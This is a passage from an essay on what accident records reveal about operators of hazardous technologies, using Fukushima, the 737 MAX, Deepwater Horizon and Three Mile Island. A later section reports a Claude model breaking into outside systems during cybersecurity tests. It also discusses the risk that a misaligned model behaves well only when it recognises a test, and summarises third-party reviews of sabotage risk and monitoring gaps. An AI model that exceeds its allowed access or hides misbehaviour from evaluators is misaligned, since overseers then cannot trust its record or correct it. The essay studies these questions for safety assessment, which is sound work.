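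The early decision also meant that Tohoku Electric never had to choose between building an expensive new defence and accepting a known danger. Its estimate of the worst tsunami rose to 9.1 metres in the 1980s and 13.6 metres in 2002, but the site was still higher. TEPCO did face that choice when new research raised its estimates, and it responded with what the Japanese parliament's inquiry called "delaying tactics", such as lobbying and presenting alternative studies. This counts heavily against TEPCO, but we don't know how Tohoku Electric would have behaved with a plant at 10 metres.

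Ryu and Meshkati conclude that the root cause was TEPCO's *safety culture*, the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats danger. They also cite the minute-by-minute support that Tohoku Electric's headquarters gave its operators during the emergency. This evidence is weaker, because it is much easier to be calm and organised in a plant that still has electricity.

TEPCO's other station on the coast, Fukushima Daini, also poses a difficulty for their conclusion. According to The Japan Times' *Culture of safety can make or break nuclear power plants* (2014), the tsunami hit Daini hard as well, but its operators improvised and brought all four reactors to a safe shutdown. A Japan Atomic Industrial Forum paper, which NS Energy summarises, compared Daiichi and Daini with Onagawa and a fourth station, Tokai Daini. It found a more mundane difference, which was that the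 other three all kept some source of power for cooling. If bad culture at TEPCO were the whole explanation, Daini should have melted down too. Culture can still explain why Daiichi was so exposed, which is the more important part of the charge.

The parliamentary inquiry, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, spread the blame more widely, criticising the government and the regulator as well as TEPCO. Its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen and prevented. The state had entrusted regulation to the same bureaucracy that was promoting nuclear power, officials put their own organisation's interests ahead of public safety, and the industry became used to resisting regulators and covering up small accidents. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the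 commission described the relationship between TEPCO and the regulator as "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator had come to serve the company it was supposed to check.

National culture is a poor explanation of why Daiichi failed and Onagawa did not. Kurokawa wrote that if other Japanese people had been in charge, "the result may well have been the same", which he traced to a national habit of obedience and reluctance to question authority. But other Japanese people were in charge at Onagawa, under the same regulator, and the result was different.

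The regulator may still have been important. The comparison cannot show the effect of the regulator or the design, because the two stations shared both. A stricter regulator might have forced TEPCO to build a wall or move its backup power, and Daiichi would then have survived despite its management. The captured regulator instead let each company decide how high to build its station, and only one of them chose well.

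This comparison also can't be used to judge reactors in general. All four stations needed power for cooling after the earthquake, and three kept it, one of them by improvising. Deciding whether to have reactors at all, as Germany did when it closed its own, requires comparing them with wind farms.

### The 737 MAX

The closest match is between two Lion Air crews who flew the same Boeing 737 MAX with the same faulty sensor. The first crew flew it to Jakarta on 28 October 2018 and landed safely. The second crew took off the next morning and crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 a similar fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX and killed 157 people.

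Boeing had given the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push the nose up in some conditions. So Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the American accident investigation board, explains that a high reading from either of the two sensors was enough to activate MCAS. Pilots could reverse the movement with a switch, but if the high reading persisted, MCAS would push again after five seconds.

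On both Lion Air flights, the left sensor read about 20 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook, which warns of a stall, and the displays on the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. After each crew retracted the wing flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The first crew countered it several times, noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and shut off the trim motor with two cutout switches. When the captain turned the motor back on, the problem returned, so he shut it off for the rest of the flight. The second crew never used the cutout switches. They countered MCAS more than twenty times in six minutes, then failed to counter it fully, and the aircraft dived.

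Langewiesche (2019), in *What Really Brought Down the Boeing 737 Max?*, argued that an industry that puts unprepared pilots in the cockpit was as much to blame as the malfunctions. In his view, the crews lacked airmanship, a feel for flying that does not come from checklists and autopilots. Indonesia's earlier safety record gives this view some support. According to a passage from his article quoted in Braverman (2019), *Why two 737-MAX airplanes crashed a year ago*, the country's rate of fatal accidents from 2003 to 2007 was 15 times the global average. The European Union and the United States barred its airlines in 2007. These figures are a decade older than the Indonesian crash, but they come from other aircraft, so MCAS cannot explain them.

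The surviving flight is his best evidence, because it shows that a crew from the same airline could save the same aircraft. Roger Cox, a retired American crash investigator, told Fortune (2018) that he wanted to know why one crew had coped and the next could not. Anyone who says MCAS made the aircraft unflyable has to address that question.

But the first crew succeeded only narrowly, and they did not respond as Boeing expected either. They had to counter the plane's nose-down push several times before they identified the problem, and they had a third, off-duty pilot with them in the cockpit. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the disagreeing instruments but left out the shaking column and the cutout switches, the two facts that would have been most useful to the next crew.

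The Ethiopian crash is harder for Langewiesche to explain. By then the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had issued an emergency directive telling pilots to use the cutout switches. The Ethiopian pilots discussed the switches, and the flight recorder suggests that they used them. But the nose was already pointing too far down, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the motor seems to have been on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. A better crew might still have recovered, but these pilots did find the remedy.

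Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, replied to Langewiesche. According to Flying's summary, he argued that MCAS was a fatal flaw that should never have passed certification, and that its failure did not look like the standard fault pilots train for. Plane & Pilot's *Going Direct* added that Boeing had concealed MCAS from pilots, and that even experienced ones struggled with the malfunction.

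The NTSB's findings strengthened this reply. Boeing had rated an unwanted MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and follow the right procedure. Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would. But it did not simulate the failed sensor, so the test pilots were not distracted by a shaking column and disagreeing displays. On all three flights, including the one that did not crash, the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

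This finding does not clear the pilots, whose actions the NTSB said it had not analysed and had left to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators. The Indonesian report listed nine contributing factors. As Molloy (2019) describes it in *Lion Air Flight 610*, Boeing set off the chain of events, but the crash would not have happened without the other factors. The Indonesian investigators also found it inappropriate to rely on pilots remembering the procedure for stopping the nose's movement, because nothing in the cockpit immediately linked the movement to that procedure (finding reproduced by AirInsight).

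Sullenberger's side seems to have the better argument about what to fix. Langewiesche may be right that excellent pilots would have saved both aircraft. But Boeing sold the MAX to airlines all over the world, and the pilots those airlines employed would be flying it. As with Bexiga's press, the design should be judged by how it fares with its usual operators. Langewiesche's argument is still a good reason to improve training, since the next malfunction will be different.

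### Checking the match

Technologies that share a name are often less alike than the name suggests. Part of the 737 MAX's appeal was its similarity to the older 737. Redesigning an existing aircraft brought simpler approval and less pilot training, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing 737 MAX* (2024). But older 737s lacked MCAS, so an airline's good record with them included no experience with that system. This problem is worse for comparisons between AI developers, because each developer mostly runs its own models.

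Anyone who says that a better operator would have prevented the accident should also say when that operator would have taken over. A careful company that took over Daiichi in 1967 could have chosen not to lower the bluff, whereas one that took over in 2010 would have inherited a site at 10 metres as part of the technology. The later company could still have moved the backup power uphill, but it would have had to pay to correct its predecessor's mistake, and some careful companies might not have discovered the danger in time.

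An operator that avoided a catastrophe is a useful comparison only if it faced the same danger. The Onagawa nuclear plant did in the 2011 tsunami, as did the Lion Air crew that landed a 737 MAX safely the day before it crashed. Other airlines also flew the MAX without crashing, but that is evidence of better pilots only if the sensors on their planes failed too. Most operators of a dangerous design go years without an accident because they don't face the conditions that would test them.

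Comparisons should also include survivors run by the operator that failed, not only those run by its rivals. Ryu and Meshkati's case looks strongest when it compares only Daiichi with Onagawa, and weaker once it includes Daini, which had the same operator as Daiichi. Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are useful for the same reason. The flight on 28 October was one, and a fuller report of it might have kept the aircraft on the ground the next morning.

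Comparing a single pair of operators can mislead, even if they are perfectly matched. Suppose two equally careful operators face the same wave and each has an even chance of surviving it. Half the time, exactly one of them will fail. Investigators will then find differences between the two, because any two organisations differ in something, and the survivor's habits will look like the reason it survived.

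A partial safeguard is to ask whether anyone could have identified the failing operator beforehand. For TEPCO the answer is partly yes, because research had shown before 2011 that its tsunami estimates were too low. In West Virginia, the obvious indicator, the number of leaks, would have singled out the wrong plant. The Los Angeles Times' *South Charleston Site's Safety Practices Called Below Par* counted at least 16 toxic releases in about a year at Union Carbide's South Charleston plant, against six at its nearby Institute plant, but the leak that sent more than 130 people to hospital was at Institute.

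## How much can a safety record prove?

People often judge an operator by its *safety record*, which includes its past accidents, near misses and violations, and how it responded to warnings. A longer history ought to be a better guide than one year of leaks. Judging by the record works reasonably well for common accidents such as crushed fingers, but catastrophes are so rare that even decades without one prove little.

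### Fifty clean years

Suppose a plant has the same chance p of a disaster every year. The chance that it goes n years without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the yearly risk were higher than that, fewer than one plant in twenty would go n years without a disaster. So 3/n is the 95% upper limit on the yearly risk, a result known as the *rule of three*.

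Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who read that an operation has a complication rate of zero. If none of the first 50 patients has died, the true death rate could still be as high as 6%.

The same calculation applies to an operator that has gone 50 years without a disaster. Its record is compatible with a 6% chance of disaster every year, or one disaster about every 17 years. The operator would need 3,000 years without a disaster to show that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 a year.

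An industry can collect those years faster. A hundred operators with 50 clean years each have 5,000 between them, which brings the limit down to 6 in 10,000. But that limit applies only to their average risk, and some of them could still be dangerous. An industry's clean record is therefore better evidence about the technology, as its usual operators run it, than about any particular operator.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule's upper limit is more pessimistic than a best guess, and that the pessimism compounds when we combine several risks. If a plant has ten critical parts and none has failed in 50 years, the rule gives each part a limit of 6% a year. Adding these up suggests that something could fail in 60% of years. But the plant as a whole has also gone 50 years without a failure, so its own limit is 6%.

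The alternative is to start from what we already know about similar plants and adjust it in light of the record. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends this and concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative". One of its reasons is that starting points that assume no knowledge can produce conflicting estimates. After 50 clean years, for example, two standard ones put the risk at about 1% and 2% a year.

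A clean record also does little to distinguish good operators from bad ones. In the invented table of plant risks, a careful operator of the hazardous technology had an accident risk of 1 in 10,000 a year and a careless one 1 in 100. The careful operator has a 99.5% chance of 50 clean years, and the careless one has a 61% chance. If we first thought an operator was equally likely to be careful or careless, then after 50 clean years there is still a 38% chance that it is careless.

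All this assumes that each year was a fair test. Fukushima Daiichi's decades without a meltdown included no tsunami high enough to flood it, so for that danger n was close to zero until the day of the disaster.

### Bad luck and bad operators

An accident is more informative than a clean year, but it may just be bad luck. The classic way to tell bad luck from a greater risk of accidents comes from munitions factories. *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings* (Greenwood and Yule, 1920) examined 584 workers who had 253 accidents among them in one shop of a factory that made high-explosive shells. If all the workers had been equally accident-prone, the number of accidents per worker should have roughly followed a *Poisson distribution*, the pattern that chance produces for rare events.

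| Accidents | Workers | Expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 397 | 379 |
| One | 133 | 163 |
| Two | 47 | 36 |
| Three | 5 | 5 |
| Four or more | 2 | 1 |

More workers had no accidents, and more had two, than would be expected from luck alone, and one worker had seven. If only luck were involved, the accidents would follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance (a measure of spread) equals the mean. Here the mean was 0.43 accidents per worker and the variance was 0.55, so luck can explain nearly four-fifths of the variance, and something else must explain the rest.

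The workers may have differed from the start, or having one accident may change the chance of having the next, for instance by making the victim nervous. Greenwood and Yule expected both to happen in reality. It is often impossible to tell the two apart from accident counts alone, because several different models can produce the same distribution (Kemp and Kemp, 2005, *Accident Proneness*).

The same difficulty arises with companies. An accident may lead a company to take more care, or leave it with less money for maintenance. And a company with the worst reactor design will look careless, just as a worker at the most dangerous machine will look accident-prone. Showing that some operators have more accidents than luck would explain therefore does not show that their management is at fault.

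If we do assume that operators have stable but different risks, there is a simple formula for estimating them. Greenwood and Yule's model treats each worker's accidents as random, but lets the underlying rate vary between workers according to a flexible curve called the gamma distribution. An operator with k accidents in t years then has an estimated yearly risk of

(a + k) / (b + t)

The numbers *a* and *b* describe the industry. Their ratio *a*/*b* is the average risk, and larger values of both mean that operators are more alike. Using them is like having already watched this operator for *b* years and seen *a* accidents.

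For the shell workers, the mean and variance imply that a is about 1.6 and b about 3.7, with the length of the original study as the unit of time. A worker who had two accidents during the study should expect about 0.8 in the next period of the same length, and a worker who had none should expect about 0.3. The first worker is more accident-prone than the second, but by much less than the raw counts suggest.

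Now take an operator that has had one disaster in 50 years, in an industry where the average is 1 in 1,000 a year. The naive estimate is one in 50, or 20 in 1,000. The formula gives much lower figures, which depend on how much operators differ. (The inputs are invented.)

| Record over 50 years | Operators differ widely (a = 0.5, b = 500) | Operators differ little (a = 5, b = 5,000) |
|---|---|---|
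| No disasters | 0.9 in 1,000 | 1.0 in 1,000 |
| One disaster | 2.7 in 1,000 | 1.2 in 1,000 |
| Two disasters | 4.5 in 1,000 | 1.4 in 1,000 |

In the first industry, half the operators have a risk below 0.5 in 1,000, while the riskiest 5% are above 3.8 in 1,000. A disaster there is fairly good evidence that the operator is one of the high-risk ones. In the second industry, 90% of operators have a risk between 0.4 and 1.8 in 1,000, so a disaster is mostly bad luck, and replacing the operator would achieve little. Clean records hardly change the risk estimate in either industry.

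We can't easily tell from the disasters themselves which industry we are in. If either had 100 operators, we would expect about five disasters in 50 years. The best clue would be an operator that had two, but the chance of seeing at least one such operator is only about 27% in the first industry and 13% in the second. To learn how much operators differ, we need to count something more common than disasters.

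### An accident under a good operator

The quality of the operator also affects what we should conclude about the technology. Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a new technology is dangerous. A good operator has a 5% chance of a serious accident if it is dangerous and 0.1% if it is not. For a poor operator, the chances are 10% and 5%. (These figures are invented too.)

If the accident happens to the good operator, the probability that the technology is dangerous follows from Bayes' theorem:

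(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.001) = 0.0100 / 0.0108 ≈ 93%

For the poor operator it is:

(0.2 × 0.10) / (0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.02 / 0.06 ≈ 33%

An accident under a good operator is 50 times as likely with a dangerous technology as with a safe one. Under a poor operator, it is only twice as likely, because poor operators have accidents with safe technologies too. So a disaster at a well-run company should worry the rest of the industry more than one at a badly run company, even though both do the same damage.

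Much of this depends on the assumption that good operators have accidents with safe technologies only 0.1% of the time. If the rate were 1%, the probability that the technology is dangerous would fall from 93% to 56%. It also depends on how confident we were before the accident that the operator was good. If we were only 90% sure, the probability that the technology is dangerous would be 70%.

Suppose we knew nothing about the operator's quality and gave it a 50% chance of being good. The accident alone would cut that chance to 15% and raise the chance that the technology is dangerous to 42%. But investigators might reason that a company with such an accident must be a poor operator, and that the accident is therefore weak evidence against the technology. They would then put the chance that the technology is dangerous at 33%, which is too low because they treated a strong suspicion about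 the operator as a certainty. Avoiding this mistake requires evidence of the operator's quality from before the accident, and different records can support opposite conclusions.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to Deepwater Horizon, the rig drilling it. The explosion killed 11 people and injured 17, according to *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), a report by the Chemical Safety Board, a US agency that investigates chemical accidents. The rig belonged to Transocean, a drilling contractor.

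The crew had an excellent record on one common measure, lost-time incidents, which are injuries that keep someone off work. Company executives had flown out that day partly to commend the workers for having none. The Chemical Safety Board's *At the time of 2010 gulf blowout, Transocean, BP, industry associations* describes a similar case at BP's refinery in Texas City on 23 March 2005. Contract workers had just come back from a lunch celebrating their low injury rate when an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. The Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012) reported that federal regulators had also given BP and Transocean awards for their safety programmes.

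BP's history of major accidents gave the opposite impression. In *Senate Hearing 111-1155*, the chair of the U.S. Senate subcommittee condemned BP's "shameful record" on worker safety. The chair's list of deaths included the 11 on Deepwater Horizon, which cannot count as independent evidence of what BP was like before that explosion. The earlier accident at BP's Texas City refinery can be used as such evidence, although a refinery is a different technology with different managers.

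So Deepwater Horizon could be seen as an accident under a good operator or a poor one, depending on which record is used. An observer who judged the operator by its injury record should have become much more worried about deepwater drilling, while one who judged it by Texas City should have become more worried about BP.

The rest of the industry preferred to blame the companies involved. The American Petroleum Institute, its main trade association, said that a single incident should not cast doubt on the industry as a whole, as Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports. The presidential commission on the spill disagreed. The Los Angeles Times (2011) quotes it as denying that the blowout came from "aberrational decisions made by rogue industry or government officials", and saying that the root causes were systemic and might well recur without significant reform. Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon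 Commission Issues Report* lists among the commission's main conclusions that identifiable mistakes by BP, Transocean and Halliburton, another contractor, put the safety culture of the entire industry in doubt.

The trade association had a point, because one blowout should raise our estimate of the risk at the company that had it much more than our estimate for other companies. But the commission relied on failures it had found at three companies, not on a count of blowouts. Contractors like Transocean and Halliburton also take the same habits to other companies' wells. This makes it hard to treat BP as the only bad operator, though it doesn't show that BP was no worse than average. To judge that, we would need to know how often crews made the same mistakes on wells that did not blow out.

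The commission also thought that the industry's clean record had contributed to the disaster. In a passage reproduced by Network Rail, it wrote that "absent major crises", and with such large profits available, the business culture "succumbed to a false sense of security". If that is right, the rule of three has another weakness, because the risk changes from year to year as people who have never seen a disaster stop preparing for one.

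None of this rules out blaming the technology. A National Academies committee called offshore drilling, especially in deep water, "an inherently hazardous activity", while the commission's first conclusion was that the companies could have prevented this blowout. A technology can be hazardous even when its operators could have prevented the accident, as with the boiler that needed cleaning every week.

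### Injuries and near misses

Small accidents would be a good guide to large ones if the same weaknesses caused both. Bates and Neyman, in *Contributions to the Theory of Accident Proneness*, developed a mathematical model of the correlation between light and severe accidents, which they called "optimistic". That optimism seems fair for a careless punch press operator, who might lose either a fingertip or a hand, but less so for a drilling rig. Handrails and hard hats prevent most of the injuries that keep people off work, but they don't stop gas from coming up the well. Engineers distinguish *personal safety*, which means preventing falls and cuts, from *process safety*, which means keeping dangerous materials under control. The Chemical Safety Board found that BP and Transocean had not stayed focused on process safety.

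Injury counts are also noisy. An operator that averages six injuries a year will, by chance, have three or fewer in about one year in seven, and nine or more about as often. A manager whose plant had three injuries may be rewarded while one whose plant had nine is reprimanded, even if their plants are identical.

Transocean called 2010 its "best year in safety performance", even though nine of its employees had died on Deepwater Horizon, and it paid its top executives two-thirds of their safety bonus (Newser's *Transocean Execs Land Fat Safety Bonuses*). Its record presumably still looked good because one accident, however deadly, hardly changes the incident rate for a whole fleet.

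Near misses look like better evidence, and there were two useful ones before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. In an earlier incident in the North Sea, a blowout preventer, the stack of valves that is supposed to seal a well in an emergency, stopped the flow in time. Transocean wrote an advisory but did not share it with the Deepwater Horizon crew. Then on 8 March 2010, six weeks before the disaster, oil and gas flowed up the Macondo well itself for 33 minutes before anyone noticed. Drillers call such an inflow a kick. BP investigated, but slides from the Chemical Safety Board show that it looked only at the geology, to lose less drilling time. Its discussions with Transocean were verbal and informal, and Transocean doesn't seem to have changed anything as a result.

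The March kick was a much better warning of the blowout than any number of minor injuries, because it involved the same mistake. The presidential commission later found that the companies had paid too little attention to signs that a blowout was coming.

The general argument for studying near misses is that they often differ from disasters only by chance. According to the Jackson Free Press, Transocean's chief executive, Steven Newman, testified in court that the difference between a serious near miss and an actual injury is sometimes "nothing more than luck", as when a piece of equipment falls on the deck instead of on a person. When an opposing lawyer asked whether luck was Transocean's safety philosophy, Newman said it was not. If he was right about luck, near misses provide much of the information that disasters do, and they are far more common.

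Suppose one in 50 kicks that a crew notices late becomes a blowout. A company with ten such kicks a year has about an 18% chance of a blowout each year. Inspectors who waited for blowouts might need a decade to be sure that something was wrong, whereas they would notice a problem from the kicks in the first year. But somebody has to estimate the one-in-50 rate, and it changes if the blowout preventers get worse.

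One can also read a near miss as good news. In the North Sea, the last safeguard worked as intended. Whether this is reassuring depends on how often a crew needs that safeguard and how often it fails. The Chemical Safety Board's slides propose tracking "frequency of challenges to protection barriers", which would count how often an operator comes to rely on its remaining defences.

How a company responds to a near miss is probably more revealing than how many it has. BP treated the March kick as a problem of lost time, which suggests what its managers were paying attention to. But investigators know about this only because the well later blew out. Other companies may have ignored similar kicks without a blowout, and nobody investigates those cases. Until someone counts them, we can't say how strongly ignored warnings predict disasters.

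### What the operator leaves out

Most safety records come from the operator. Smaller events that might predict a disaster are easier to hide than the disaster itself, and Soviet officials concealed several reactor incidents before Chernobyl. If an operator has reported no serious accidents in 50 years but would notice and report only half of them, the upper limit on the yearly chance of one doubles from 6% to 12%.

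Incomplete reporting also makes honest operators look worse. If one company has 20 near misses and reports them all, while another has 60 and reports 10, the second looks twice as safe despite having three times as many near misses. A regulator that punishes companies for the near misses they report will soon receive fewer reports, whether or not near misses become less common. The same problem affects counts of AI incidents.

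An operator can also be honest and still not know its own record. In July 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, disclosed that Claude had broken into real outside computer systems three times during cybersecurity tests. An evaluation partner had mistakenly connected the tests to the open internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, or logs of what its models did. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, it noticed that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in from January (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

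Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. The search found the four known break-ins again and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but by the same reasoning as the rule of three, a search that finds all four known cases could still miss about half of all cases.

The January break-in involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the model posed very little risk of catastrophic sabotage, but said METR would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. The break-in doesn't strictly contradict this, since it happened in testing. But it belonged in the model's safety record, and neither METR nor Anthropic knew about it at the time of the review.

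Other gaps have since come to light. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had discovered an eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological safeguards. When Anthropic filed to go public, it warned investors that its monitoring does not cover every use of its models and may miss subtle misbehaviour (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*). Anthropic disclosed these gaps itself, so a rival that had disclosed nothing would not necessarily have a better record.

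An AI system might also conceal its own failures. *Misalignment* means that an AI system knowingly acts against what its developer or user intends, and a misaligned model might behave well whenever it recognises a test. The usual statistics make no allowance for this, because a technology such as a boiler does not behave better during an inspection. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR marked itself "uncertain" on that claim, partly because it expected the model to recognise that many of the test scenarios were artificial.

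### Clean records from weak technology

An operator may have a clean record simply because its technology has not been powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. In the invented table, a careless operator of the benign technology has the same yearly risk as a careful operator of the hazardous one, 1 in 10,000. Their records will look alike for centuries. But if the careless operator switches to the hazardous technology, its yearly risk rises to 1 in 100, an increase we could not have predicted from its record.

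This is the main difficulty in interpreting the record of AI developers so far. In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026), in which it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. METR assessed this claim in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought that Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

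Limited capabilities are a good reason to expect no catastrophe this year, but they give little reason to trust the operator with next year's model. If the safeguards had stopped a series of capable and determined models, each occasion would count as a trial, and we could at least apply the rule of three. If the models could not have caused a catastrophe anyway, even millions of conversations without one amount to almost no trials.

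Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions. Some evidence missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. An overseer that relies on the operator's evidence can find flaws in the operator's argument, but it is less likely to find incidents the operator has missed.

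A year earlier, METR (2025) had given a similar reassurance, judging the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 to be low partly because the model's capabilities were limited. This argument has to be made again for each stronger model, and it requires good evidence of what the model cannot do. In March 2026, METR complained that Anthropic's main evidence on how well Opus 4.6 could work on its own was a small survey of employees.

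By November there was more reason to doubt the argument. One danger Anthropic tracks is that AI will speed up AI research, so that more powerful models arrive faster than anyone can make them safe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had much better access for this work, including extensive non-public data. But in METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

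## Can good management and oversight make a hazardous technology safe?

Accident records prove little about rare disasters, so researchers have also studied how accidents unfold inside organisations and how some organisations seem to avoid them. The most pessimistic of these researchers, the American sociologist Charles Perrow, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. If he was right, replacing a careless operator of such a technology with a careful one only delays a serious accident.

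### Normal accidents

Perrow started from the fact that something is always broken in a large plant. A single fault usually has an obvious effect, and the staff fix it. The danger comes when two or three small faults combine in a way nobody anticipated. A plant with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of faults and 161,700 groups of three, so its designers can't study them all.

Two properties of a system determine whether such a combination becomes a disaster. A system has *complex interactions* when its parts affect each other in ways that the operators don't expect and can't see. For example, a leak from one pipe might soak the wiring of an unrelated pump. A car assembly line has thousands of parts but mostly simple interactions, since each station affects the next and anyone can see where the line has stopped. A system has *tight coupling* when it has little slack. Each step follows quickly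 from the last, and nobody can pause the process to think.

Perrow thought that complexity and tight coupling were each manageable alone. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a lecturer falls ill the students can wait a week. A dam is tightly coupled, but the ways it can fail are fairly easy to understand. A reactor is both, so its operators will sooner or later misunderstand what is happening because it is complex, and the misunderstanding will do damage before they can correct it because it is tightly coupled. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. Policymakers still need to know how often to expect one, because an accident that is bound to happen eventually might come once a decade or once in 100,000 years.

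The theory also implies that extra safeguards can do harm, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Adding ten devices to the plant with 100 parts creates 1,045 new pairs of parts. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal that the designers had added late as a safety measure came loose, blocked the flow of coolant and caused a partial meltdown.

Even a safeguard that works may add little safety. In an invented example, a plant has two safeguards, and each fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 times. But if a flood disables all the safeguards at once in 10 out of 10,000 cases, the pair fails about 11 times in 10,000. A third such safeguard lowers that only to about 10. If the third one also causes an accident 2 times in 10,000, the total rises to about 12, and the plant is slightly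 more dangerous than it was with two.

In a complex system, the person nearest a problem needs the freedom to act on it, but a tightly coupled system needs fast, rehearsed responses under central control. Perrow doubted that one organisation could provide both. Shaba (2015), in *What can we learn from the various non-technical accident causation theories?*, illustrates the problem with the last minutes on Deepwater Horizon. An engineer beside the panel that could disconnect the rig from the burning well said he needed permission, and someone shouted that only the rig's manager could give it.

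Perrow concluded that societies should give up nuclear weapons and nuclear power, because their accidents could be catastrophic and the alternatives were tolerable. He thought aviation and chemical plants were worth keeping and improving.

### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory while studying an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of Unit 2 stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure. The valve should have closed within seconds but stuck open, letting cooling water escape.

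A control-room light showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the valves on their pipes shut after maintenance. When the water level rose in the tank that controls the reactor's pressure, the operators concluded that the reactor had too much water, when it had far too little, and cut back the emergency supply. More than two hours passed before anyone closed off the leak, and about half the core melted, although little radiation escaped.

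Three Mile Island looks like a textbook normal accident. Several small faults combined, the instruments misled the crew, and the damage happened before they understood it. But the commission that President Carter appointed, under the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded that the equipment was good enough to keep the accident minor if people had not failed. It said the basic problems lay with people, including the company's managers, the manufacturer and the regulator as well as the crew, whose training it found poor. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) similarly stresses that the plant's staff had got used to handling small anomalies informally, so information about danger never reached anyone who could act on it.

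The best evidence for the commission's view is an earlier incident at Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor also built by Babcock & Wilcox, where the same kind of valve stuck open in September 1977. The crew there also saw the water level rise and cut back the emergency supply. But the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the crew closed off the leak after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned colleagues in writing that the same event at full power could well damage the core. Neither the manufacturer nor the regulator passed the lesson on to the operators of other plants before the accident at Three Mile Island.

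The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins therefore denied that Three Mile Island was a normal accident. Most of the strange combination of faults had already happened once, so nobody needed to foresee it. Perrow's defenders can reply that warnings are easy to pick out afterwards, and that a manufacturer gets many memos about events that never recur. Both points are generally true, but this memo correctly described the valve, the mistake and the consequence.

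The Davis-Besse incident is also a reason not to blame the crew alone. Two crews at different companies made the same mistake with the same misleading instruments, which suggests that a third would have made it too. A better crew might not have helped much, but a warning to operators from the manufacturer or regulator about what had happened at Davis-Besse probably would have. Calling the accident "unforeseeable" is therefore too vague without saying who should have foreseen it. It may have been quite foreseeable to the manufacturer a year earlier, even if the crew in the control room at 4 a.m. could hardly have foreseen it.

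### Organisations that seem to manage it

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, looked for organisations that ran dangerous and complicated systems with very few serious accidents. Their main examples were American air traffic control and aircraft carrier flight decks. On the flight decks, young crews with high turnover launch and land jets about a minute apart, next to fuel and bombs.

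These *high-reliability organisations* had ways around Perrow's dilemma. A carrier has a strict hierarchy, but even the most junior sailor on deck can stop a landing. Several people watch each operation to catch each other's mistakes. Crews train constantly and report their own errors without expecting punishment. In a favourite story from this research, a sailor admitted to losing a tool on deck, where an engine could have sucked it in. The officers sent the airborne aircraft to land elsewhere while the crew searched, and then praised the sailor in front of the crew.

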